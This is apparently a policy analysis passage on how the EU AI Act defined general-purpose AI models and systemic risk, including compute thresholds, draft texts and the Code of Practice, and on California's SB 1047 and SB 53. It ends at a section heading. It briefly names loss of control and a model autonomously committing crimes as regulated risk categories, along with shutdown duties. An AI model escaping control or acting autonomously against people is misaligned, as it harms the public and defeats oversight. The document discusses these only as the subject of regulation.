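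Future-proofing is a reasonable explanation for avoiding "foundation model". Parliament's definition required training on broad data at scale, so it would have excluded an equally versatile model built by some other method. The final definition mentions such training only as an example. Future-proofing is a less convincing reason to avoid "frontier", which names no technique. A better explanation is that the lawmakers wanted basic duties for ordinary general-purpose models as well as the leading ones, and "frontier" would have excluded most of these models.

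The recruitment example shows how far the duties moved. Here we assume that the model's developer is a large company that neither intends nor forbids high-risk uses.

| Text | Duties on the model's developer | Duties on the firm that builds the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None | All high-risk duties |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | None, expressly | All high-risk duties |
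| French draft, May 2022 | A selection of the high-risk duties, plus helping the firm | All high-risk duties |
| Council position, December 2022 | A similar selection, after a later Commission act | All high-risk duties |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Article 28b, whatever the use | All high-risk duties |
| Final Act, 2024 | Technical documentation, information for the firm, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data | All high-risk duties |

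The developer's obligations were heaviest in the middle of the process. France and Parliament had both wanted the developer to manage risks, but for a model outside the strictest tier, the final Act mostly requires disclosure. The recruitment firm's duties hardly changed, but the firm gained a right to information about the model.

### Reading Article 3(63)

The final definition covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and that others can build into their own systems or applications. It applies however the developer supplies the model.

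"Significant generality" was a late addition, absent from the presidency's note of 28 November. The Act does not define it, but a recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, should count as having it. The phrase gives a developer another ground for arguing that its model is too specialised, though it seems to repeat what "a wide range of distinct tasks" already conveys.

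The word "competently" sets a minimum quality. Without it, even a very bad model would qualify as general-purpose, because almost any language model will attempt a translation, a poem and a legal summary if asked. But the Act does not specify which tasks a model must perform or how well, so whoever applies the definition has to decide both.

The research exemption covers models that developers use for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing them on the market. An experimental model can therefore stay outside the definition until its developer offers it to others or puts it into a product. In September 2023, Microsoft had asked for an exemption for foundation models that companies did not place on the market. The final wording partly meets that request, but this does not show that the request led to it. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*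 (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the law as largely a product-safety regulation, and such laws normally apply when a product reaches the market.

Article 3(66) separately defines a general-purpose AI *system*, which is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. ChatGPT is a system, and it runs on a GPT model. A company's duties depend on which of the two it provides. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model provides a system and does not take on the model developer's duties. OpenAI has both sets of duties because it provides both the model and the system.

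Genna thinks lawmakers deliberately chose a very wide definition because a narrower one would have left out relevant businesses, and warns that this may lead to constant litigation. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues (2024) compared the terms in the competing drafts and concluded that a definition should be based on general-purpose capabilities, measured by standardised evaluations. The final text does base its definition on such capabilities. But no standard evaluation of generality existed, and developers needed to know whether they were covered before their duties began on 2 August 2025.

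### A number for "generality"

The AI Office consulted on draft guidelines in April 2025. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Model Guidelines*, the office considered benchmarks "too immature" to classify models reliably, and it did not list the tasks a model had to perform. Instead, it proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its training took more than 10^22 operations.

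The Commission's final guidelines, published that July, raised the figure to 10^23 and described it as an indicative criterion. The model must also be able to generate language, as text or audio, or to produce images or video from text. The change matters most for small models. By the usual formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches each figure after training on this much text:

draft: 10^22 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 trillion tokens

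final: 10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 17 trillion tokens

A billion-parameter model trained on five trillion tokens would have been in scope under the draft but falls below the final threshold of 10^23 operations, even though the Act's recital suggests that models of about this size are general enough. GPT-3, trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10^23 operations and is above the threshold. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, took several hundred times less than 10^23. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* lists BERT as a foundation model and treats that term as equivalent to the Act's "general-purpose AI model", but under the guidelines BERT used too little compute to count as general-purpose.

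Under the guidelines, a model whose training passes the compute figure still falls outside the definition if it does only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, increasing the resolution of images, playing chess or video games, or modelling the weather. Speech recognition had been among the first examples of a general-purpose function in the Slovenian and French drafts, but by 2025 a model that did nothing else was an example of what the term excludes. A large protein model would probably be outside too, although President Biden's 2023 order had set a special low threshold to cover such models. In exceptional cases, a model below the compute figure can meet the definition if it is general enough.

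The guidelines also deal with companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. Its duties then cover only what it changed. In the April draft the line was a third of the *threshold*, about 3 × 10^21 operations, for every ordinary general-purpose model regardless of size. Take the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, which needed 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and a business that fine-tunes it with 1% as much compute:

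business's compute: 0.01 × 6.3 × 10^24 = 6.3 × 10^22

line in the draft: about 3 × 10^21

line in the final guidelines: 6.3 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10^24

The business would have been about twenty times over the draft threshold but is far below the final one. However, if it cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines substitute a threshold of a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, and the same work makes the business a provider. A developer that does not disclose its training compute can therefore create duties for its customers.

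Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, so a company may dispute the guidelines. The guidelines still matter in practice because the AI Office enforces the rules on these models.

The presidency's 2023 note recommended "general-purpose AI model" as a technology-neutral term, but officials now apply it by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, regards the compute thresholds as a significant departure from neutrality and doubts that training compute is a sufficient, or even necessary, measure of risk. The legal article *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* also finds that the special provisions for general-purpose models departed from neutrality, but it concludes that they made the Act's scope better and more durable.

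CERRE's doubt about risk applies less here than to the strictest tier, because the 10^23 figure is meant to indicate generality. More training usually gives a model that writes text a wider range of skills. The figure will become outdated as training methods improve, but the Commission can revise its guidelines without amending the Act.

### How far the term has spread

The survey by Schwab and colleagues found that by July 2026, seventeen of twenty jurisdictions outside the US and China, all but Peru, South Africa and Switzerland, had at least one official definition of general-purpose AI or a similar concept. That count overstates the spread of the EU's concept, because the survey also includes definitions of narrower classes such as generative AI. Of the 52 definitions it found, just over two-thirds do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is central to the EU's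 definition. Eighteen define generative AI only by the content it produces.

Few governments have copied the EU's way of deciding which models are in scope. In fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions, a model is covered if it matches a written description, produces a named kind of content, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability trigger and let an authority designate a model. South Korea also considers how people use the model.

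The distinction between model and system has spread the least. Half of the definitions describe a model and only four describe a system in the EU's sense, while eight use the word "system" but list the properties of a model. The EU is the only jurisdiction that separates the two in binding law. Elsewhere, a developer may be unable to tell whether a rule covers the training of its model or only the products that others build with it. The Slovenian and French drafts differed on this question.

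The five binding instruments that define the class are the AI Act, a Korean statute and its enforcement decree, an Australian online safety standard and a Brazilian resolution on the courts' use of AI. The survey scores definitions on six features and finds that only the EU's definitions cover all six. But Schwab and colleagues drew those features partly from the AI Act, and they acknowledge that this favours the EU.

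## "Systemic risk": how the EU chose which models get the strictest rules

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has two tiers of duties. All developers of these models must document them and disclose information about them. Developers of models "with systemic risk" must also test the models, look for and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents, and secure the models against attack. Releasing a model as open source removes some of the basic duties but none of the stricter ones. In late 2023, negotiators argued over whether to have the stricter tier, and then over how to choose the models in it.

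The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces its move into EU technology law. After the 2008 crisis, the EU defined it as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. One bank's failure can pose such a risk because it can bring down other banks. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, later used the term for harms such as the spread of illegal content, and applied it to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Both uses of the term concern how far a harm can spread. The AI Act also mentions spread, but it starts from how capable a single model is.

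### Three tiers in October 2023

Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, proposed three tiers for the trilogue of 24 October. According to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), all foundation models would have had some transparency duties, and "very capable foundation models", which Spain wanted to identify by training compute, would have had more. The third tier was for widely used general-purpose systems, identified by their number of registered business or retail users.

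In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google objected to classifying models by compute or user numbers. Besides the usual objection that better training methods make compute figures outdated, it argued that two models with equal compute could differ greatly in safety if only one developer had checked its data for bias and kept testing the model after release. Google thought user numbers were no better, because a company learns them only after release and because a model with few users can do great harm if those users make decisions in critical sectors. It wanted regulators to judge models by test results, much as crash tests measure a car's safety without anyone examining how it was made.

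Google was right that compute is an imperfect measure, but its alternative was not ready. Google acknowledged in its paper that suitable tests were "not commonly established", and it wanted voluntary codes to settle them. The law would then have had an upper tier but no agreed way to decide which models belonged in it. Google's tests would also have taken safeguards into account, so a developer might have moved a dangerous model out of the tier by filtering its answers. President Biden's order, signed six days after the trilogue, covered such models despite their safeguards.

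The European AI Forum, which represents European AI companies, made its statement jointly with the German model developer Aleph Alpha and two smaller firms, Lengoo and Nyonic. They said compute did not correlate with capability, except that it might indicate a large model. This was overstated, since even Google accepted that larger models were more capable when the design, training method and data stayed the same.

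These companies proposed to sort models by openness. A developer that published its model, an account of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have had no duties beyond those for all foundation models. Closed models would have needed regular outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards. This would have favoured companies that publish their models over rivals such as OpenAI. It would also have applied the lightest rules to the models that are hardest to withdraw once somebody finds a danger.

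Some civil-society groups wanted the strictest rules to cover more models. RCG, a group working on global catastrophic risks, proposed a compute threshold of 10^24 operations, which only seven models then exceeded. It argued that a lower threshold would be harder to enforce and would cover models that pose less risk.

### France, Germany and Italy object

The talks broke down on 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy refused to accept the stricter tier. Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models* reports that the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of rules for foundation models in the law itself. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes their position to pressure from Aleph Alpha and the French developer Mistral. It objects that nobody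 would have checked whether companies followed the codes or punished those that did not.

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, acknowledged on 15 November that leaving foundation models to later implementing acts might end the deadlock. But he added that "delegating is not the desired scenario", Mangin reports in *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the law would be a historic failure.

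Industry was divided. Stanford CRFM, the research centre whose members had coined "foundation model", listed the positions on 1 December. Mistral complained about the cost of compliance, and members of the trade association DigitalEurope opposed a two-tier system. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted requirements for foundation models, as it had the year before, because its members mostly build on other companies' models. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, favoured tiers because they would let competitors to the big companies emerge without onerous restrictions. Her argument is a good answer to Mistral if the threshold is high enough to exempt such competitors from the stricter tier.

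The Stanford researchers proposed basing the upper tier on demonstrated impact, measured for instance by how many paying customers a model has, how many applications are built on it, or how many people use those applications. The AI Office would have set the threshold. This test is closer to the older meaning of "systemic", but it would apply only after a model had spread widely. It is also harder to apply to open models, whose developers can't easily see who uses them. The researchers suggested requiring everyone who builds on a model to declare that they use it, as scientists cite the papers they rely on.

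The French, German and Italian governments had wanted codes in place of binding rules. The deal included binding rules but kept a role for codes, which Agence Europe reported would help developers of systemic-risk models comply with the law.

### From the November text to the final Act

On 28 November the Spanish presidency of the Council of the EU sent the member states a draft with two tiers of models and two numerical tests for the upper tier. The draft presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order. It also presumed that a model had a significant impact on the EU's internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

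"High-impact capabilities" meant capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Bletchley Declaration had defined frontier AI in nearly the same words at the start of that month. The EU avoided the word "frontier" but used the idea to define its upper tier.

The draft was unclear whether a model had to meet both tests. Its classification article listed them with neither "and" nor "or" between them. The next article required a developer to notify the Commission if its model met either, which suggests one was enough. But the draft's definition of a systemic-risk model required high-impact capabilities, which a model could lack even if many businesses used it.

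Eight days later, on 6 December, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) lowered the compute figure and removed the user test from the classification article. The final Act kept both changes.

| | Presidency text, 28 November 2023 | Compromise text, 6 December 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that creates a presumption | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 | More than 10^25 |
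| 10,000 business users | Second presumption in the article | One factor in an annex | One factor in Annex XIII |
| Other factors for designating a model | Size of model or dataset, training cost, benchmarks | Adds compute, types of input and output, autonomy, access to tools, number of end-users | Much the same as in December |
| Changing the thresholds | Commission may, by implementing act | Commission may, by delegated act | Commission must when necessary, by delegated act |
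| Who must evaluate the model | Every general-purpose developer | Upper tier only | Upper tier only |

These changes brought some models into the upper tier and may have taken others out. Suppose one model takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train and has 200 business customers. The final Act presumes that it belongs in the upper tier, but the November text contained no presumption that covered it. Suppose another takes 3 × 10^24 operations and has 12,000 business customers in the EU. On the "either" reading of the November text, its developer would have had to notify the Commission. Under the final Act, it stays in the lower tier unless the Commission designates it.

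The duties also changed. The November draft would have required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it by standard methods. The December text required this only in the upper tier, and added adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. The upper tier therefore became easier to enter through compute and its duties became stricter, while other models had lighter duties. This looks like a bargain between the two sides, though the drafts do not record one.

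The change from implementing to delegated acts affects who controls later revisions. Member-state representatives supervise implementing acts through a committee, while Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act. The presidency wrote in its note that it might have to concede some delegated acts to Parliament.

### Who lowered the figure?

The drafts show that the change was made between 28 November and 6 December, but not who asked for it. The December text refers to an earlier "Commission compromise proposal", so Commission officials were evidently drafting by then, though they may have been writing down someone else's demand. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, which suggests that no figure had an agreed technical basis.

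At a press briefing after the deal, the Commission said it had chosen the criterion to include important generative models. According to Techzine, officials left companies to work out whether existing models were covered. GPT-4 probably explains the lower threshold, because its estimated 2 × 10^25 training operations put it above the new figure but below the old one of 10^26. Under the old threshold, the strictest part of the law would probably have applied to no model then in existence, unless one qualified through its number of users or an official decision. Parliament had written its rules on foundation models with ChatGPT in mind and would have found this hard to accept.

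Experts then disagreed about whether 10^25 was too high or too low. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) called it too high on 9 December, the day after the deal, saying that as far as he knew, only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. The following March, Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He reasoned that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million, probably including Mistral.

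Hacker was counting the models of 2023, while Clark was thinking mostly about those soon to come, so their predictions are compatible. Together they explain why the Act includes a way to change the figure. Recital 111 calls it an "initial threshold" that the EU should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 51 instructs the Commission to make these adjustments, but only "when necessary", and sets no date for a review.

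### How a model enters the tier, and how it can leave

A model can enter the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In the drafts of late 2023, the classification article gave this decision to the AI Office, although the article on procedure gave a similar power to the Commission. By February 2024, the version reproduced in *Classification of general purpose AI models* (2024) gave both powers to the Commission. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that deserves attention.

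The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition. The December draft added that the two weeks could also start when the developer learns that its model *will* meet the condition, so the Commission can learn of a model before it has been trained. The reason given in the Act's recitals, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, is that companies allocate computing resources well before training and so know early that a model will meet the condition.

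The developer may then argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The model stays in the tier unless the developer shows this. The right to rebut was already in the November draft, so the negotiators did not add it to compensate for the lower threshold. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares it to a large technology company's right to dispute its status as a "gatekeeper" under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a platform must go to court to dispute its status.

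It is less clear what a successful rebuttal would need to prove. Article 51 seems to make high-impact capabilities enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues argue that they can't be enough, because a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards would then be classified this way even if it posed no such risk. They conclude that the model must also present a systemic risk as the Act defines it. Under their reading, a developer could rebut the classification by showing that its model doesn't present that risk, but this again raises the question of how much its safeguards should count.

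The Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes designation as a way to reach models with an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced ones, and mentions criteria such as the number of users, scalability and access to tools. This keeps the presidency's idea of regulating popular models, but a developer can no longer tell from its user numbers alone whether the strict duties apply.

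### Two definitions of systemic risk

The definition of systemic risk changed even more than the thresholds did.

| Element | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 | Final Article 3(65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | "Specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models | Same | Same |
| Economic effect | Serious harm to "products, capital and services" | Significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach" | Significant impact on the Union market, due to reach *or* due to negative effects |
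| Likelihood | "Potential to cause" harm | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects | Same |
| Interests named | Society as a whole, national security, public policy, public health | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | Same as December |
| Spread | No condition | Can spread at scale along the value chain | Same |

"Public security" replaced "national security" in the text. The drafts contain no explanation for the change, but the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the original wording could have led to a dispute about whether the EU had the power to regulate it. The change probably excluded little in practice, since a cyber attack on a power grid, for example, also threatens public security.

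The addition of fundamental rights mattered more. The November definition could have covered widespread discrimination only as harm to society as a whole. The December text included fundamental rights in the definition, and its recital listed models that "give rise to harmful bias and discrimination" among the risks. Parliament is the most likely source of this change because it had included fundamental rights in its own rules for foundation models in June, although the drafts do not give a source.

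The December definition of systemic risk required both a significant market impact due to the model's reach and harmful effects. The final Act replaced "and with" by "or due to", so the market impact can now result from either the reach or the harmful effects. For example, a model with only a few hundred users might be able to help one of them start an epidemic. Its developer could have argued under the December wording that the risk was not systemic because the model had little reach. Under the final wording, the foreseeable effects on public health can be the source of the market impact, even if the model has few users.

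Hacker and colleagues still object to the requirement that a systemic risk affect the Union market. If "market" means commerce, it fits badly with harms such as false information that damages public debate. They would rather delete the requirement, but if it stays, they would read "market" as one that is shaped by law and includes the protection of rights. That reading is plausible because the Act lists effects on fundamental rights as one cause of market impact, but deleting the phrase would be clearer.

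The condition that a risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities stayed the same throughout and caused most of the later trouble. Soon after the deal, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* asked whether this condition would exclude well-known risks of smaller models even when those risks became systemic. OpenAI's list of risks for GPT-4 included false answers, bias, disinformation and breaches of privacy. Less capable models shared several of these risks.

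### From six risks to four in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details of systemic risk to a code of practice and contains no binding list of such risks. Independent experts drafted the code for the AI Office, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the law. The first draft, from November 2024, named six types of systemic risk, while the final text, from July 2025, specifies four.

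| Risk in the first draft | Treatment in the final Code |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Specified risk |
| Cyber offence | Specified risk |
| Loss of control | Specified risk |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Specified risk, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Automated AI research | A capability to consider when looking for risks |
| Large-scale discrimination | A matter to consider when looking for risks |

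The third draft, of March 2025, had already moved discrimination out of the main list. Companies that sign the Code must always assess the four specified risks. For other risks, they follow a structured process that starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. They then ask whether a particular risk has the characteristics in the Act's definition. A company therefore has to consider discrimination, but it can skip the full assessment if it concludes that its model's biases are not a systemic risk.

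The Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, but the Code's list of specified risks barely mentions them except under manipulation. Hacker and colleagues call this a "fundamental rights gap". They doubt that companies or the AI Office will pay much attention to discrimination when the Code focuses on other risks. A biased model can affect hiring, lending and content moderation at once because many firms build on it, and someone turned down by several employers may never learn why.

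There is a serious case for leaving discrimination off the mandatory list. The Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most capable models, and small, old models discriminate too. Hacker and colleagues review mixed evidence on whether bias grows with capability. Some studies find that the latest training methods reduce explicit bias, while others find that implicit bias rises with model size. A longer list would also have made costs harder to predict, a concern during drafting. The Act also has separate rules for AI in uses such as recruitment and credit, where testers can check actual decisions for bias.

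However, the argument from specificity would also exclude manipulation and cyber offence, which the Code specifies as systemic risks, because older models can also produce disinformation and help with cyber attacks. Hacker and colleagues find it most convincing to treat a risk as specific to advanced models if those models make it significantly greater. On that reading, discrimination cannot be excluded in advance, because whether it qualifies depends on evidence. Their own case for including it is also inconclusive. It relies largely on the wider use of advanced models and users' greater trust in them, and wide use is more a matter of reach than of capability.

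The separate rules for high-risk uses don't fill the whole gap, because many chatbot conversations fall outside the listed uses, even when someone asks for advice about jobs or housing. The Commission seems to regard the wider category as still open. Its announcement of the July 2025 guidelines, which EU Reporter reprinted, listed risks to fundamental rights as its first example of systemic risk. Requiring providers to assess the risk of discrimination only for very widely used models would have answered some of the objections about cost, but would have needed the user test that the negotiators had moved to an annex.

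### When a model is no longer among the most advanced

Hacker and colleagues' more basic objection is that the Act confuses two questions: which risks are systemic, meaning that they can do large-scale harm and spread, and which models should carry the strictest duties. The Act ties both to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) even describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

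The result, according to the paper, is a "moving target problem". When better models appear, an older one may lose the systemic-risk label even though people use it in the same ways and it can do the same damage. The paper gives the example of image models well behind the frontier that people use to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent. If progress slows and many models perform about equally well, it also becomes unclear which are the most advanced. The DSA avoids this problem because an old platform keeps its duties as long as it has enough users.

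This objection needs qualifying, because the presumption depends on a fixed threshold. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations stays above the threshold however far its rivals get ahead. It would lose the label only if the Commission raised the threshold or accepted the developer's argument that the model no longer presented a systemic risk. Being overtaken would help the developer make that argument, since the definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the best models. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, every model between the old and new thresholds would lose the presumption, including any with millions of users. The Commission could still designate one of these models, but only if it found the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the leading models.

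The best defence of the Act is that its strictest rules should cover different models as newer and stronger ones appear. Nobody yet knows what the newest and strongest models can do, and regulators with limited staff can learn most by examining them first. The European Commission expects the set of covered models to change with the state of the art and with "societal adaptation" to more advanced models. For example, once many models can find a type of software flaw, defenders have had time to repair it, and strict duties on one old model would prevent little harm. Hacker and colleagues concede much of this, accepting that a legislator may limit the strictest duties by compute, capability, release date or company size to spare small firms, give a clear rule or concentrate enforcement.

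That defence justifies covering only some models, but not defining the risk itself by how those models rank. An old model can still make fake sexual images that society has not adapted to. The paper's remedy is to define systemic risk by the harm and set the threshold for covered models separately. At first this might not change which developers have strict duties, but it would let the EU extend those duties to an older or smaller model without first showing that it rivals the best ones.

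So far the Commission has had the opposite problem, because a fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026, four months before the rules became enforceable, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would keep the tier small, but it would also remove older models whose risks might not have changed.

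## California: from "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

California's legislators also started with a training-compute threshold, but set it at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. State senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills that used this threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against "critical harm", whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish what they are doing about "catastrophic risk".

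### "Hazardous capability" and "critical harm"

The first text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, dated 7 February 2024, covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train "in 2024", and any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Under a further clause, falling short on one benchmark would not exempt a model if its general ability was similar.

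The literal wording of the compute test covered only models trained in 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, explains in a footnote that the drafters had meant to remove the date and that Wiener had agreed to do so. The date stayed in the performance test, which set the standard at what a model of that size could do in 2024.

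The bill defined a "hazardous capability" as the ability to enable any of four harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model. "Critical harm" was simply the name for a harm on this list:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
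- at least $500 million of damage by a model that acts autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a person
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

A developer of a covered model could avoid most of the duties by making what the bill called a "positive safety determination". This meant certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, even after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring one out. A developer that could not make this determination had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. It also could not start training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

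Wiener told the Senate committee that the largest existing models had used only about 10^25 operations, and that tests on them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. Nobody could rule out such capabilities in the next generation, he argued, so developers should begin testing with that generation. His argument justifies a threshold somewhat above the models of early 2024, but it doesn't explain the choice of 10^26 specifically, which was also the figure in President Biden's executive order.

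A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the threshold would be obsolete within a year. It also argued that "equating model size to risk" made the definition both too broad and too narrow, since a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. The committee agreed that the performance test was unclear, because the bill did not specify who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used".

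The coalition also claimed that developers could not test a model without training it and could not train it without declaring it safe. The committee correctly answered that the bill required developers only to determine *whether* they could make the declaration, and that those who could not were free to train under safeguards. But the committee also expected most developers to be unable to make the declaration before training, so few could have avoided the safeguards at that stage.

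The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks and supported the bill, thought the list of harms was too short. It wanted the weapons clause to count damage to property. A radiological device that made a city centre uninhabitable without killing many people would have qualified only under the vague final clause. The Institute also called the $500 million figure "remarkably high" and doubted that anyone could apply it in early tests, when nobody knows what an attack would cost, but the figure stayed in the bill.

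### The cost floor and the rule for fine-tuned models

The Senate passed SB 1047 in May by 32 votes to 1. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described a definition that no longer included the performance test. A model now had to cost more than $100 million to train as well as exceed the compute threshold.

| | February 2024 | June 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
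|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Same as June |
| Fine-tuned version of a covered model | A "derivative", however much training it adds | A covered model in its own right from 3 × 10^25 operations | Same, but the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million |
| Changing the thresholds | New legislation | State agency may change the compute figures from 2027, but not the $100 million | Similar power, under a Board of Frontier Models |

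The developer would have worked out the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million:

10^26 ÷ $100 million = 10^18 operations per dollar

If the price then halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, and a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 is no longer covered. The agency could not have corrected this by lowering the compute threshold, because the model would still have cost less than $100 million to train. Its power to change the compute threshold would have been useful mainly for raising it. Supporters presented the fixed $100 million figure as a protection for small companies. Zvi stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that nobody could change the figure "without passing another law".

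Start-ups feared the cost of compliance. The Assembly committee replied that the bill did not affect anyone training a model for less than $100 million, which would have exempted nearly all of them. The bill would have covered a start-up that spent more than that on one training run, but such a company can afford a risk assessment.

Developers of open models were harder to reassure, because anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public. They feared that the bill would require a remote off switch and that it would hold them responsible for other people's changes. The June text addressed the first fear by requiring a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. The committee wrote that the open source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch".

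The fine-tuning rule dealt with part of the second fear. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties. That figure is 30% of 10^26, close to the one-third share that the European Commission chose in 2025, but it was fixed, so it would have been only 3% of the operations for an original model that took 10^27. The $10 million condition, added later, would have made no difference at first, because fine-tuning on that scale costs $30 million at 10^18 operations per dollar. The price of computing would have had to fall by two-thirds before the condition excluded anyone.

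The original developer remained responsible for models fine-tuned below the threshold. It could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model *or a derivative* would cause or enable critical harm. A company that publishes its weights can't monitor and block users the way a company that keeps them private can, so it would have had to show that the model was safe even after others had removed the safeguards. Wiener's amendments did not remove this difference, and could hardly have done so without exempting the models that are hardest to recall.

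A later draft on LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim it by giving "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe, which was an easier standard to meet than ruling out the possibility of danger. The Assembly committee then had the exemption removed, so the full duties would have applied to every covered model. The committee also made "critical harm" the main term and added mass casualties to the cyberattack and autonomous-crime clauses, which had covered only monetary damage.

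According to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Wiener made further significant amendments on 15 August in response to industry advice. One dropped plans for a new Frontier Model Division to oversee developers.

### Newsom's veto

*California Dreamin* (2024), a note by the law firm Foley & Lardner, singles out the choice of covered models as Newsom's concern. His message appears in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an Assembly committee analysis. Newsom wrote that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even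 the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

Newsom was right that size is a poor guide to danger. Drug-discovery programs that can design poisons take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and Biden's order had set a lower threshold for biological models. This is a reason to extend the bill to small, dangerous models, but the veto left both these and the large models unregulated.

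Newsom's point about use is weaker for the harms in this bill. When a bank uses a model to approve loans, the risk depends on the setting, and rules for lending can address it. But the same general chatbot that suggests recipes can also help someone with a pathogen, without being used in a "high-risk environment." In April, the trade associations had made an argument about size similar to Newsom's, but the similarity does not show that he took it from them.

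Newsom accepted the need for safety rules but wanted them to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He asked a group of experts to provide the basis for a new law.

### The expert report of June 2025

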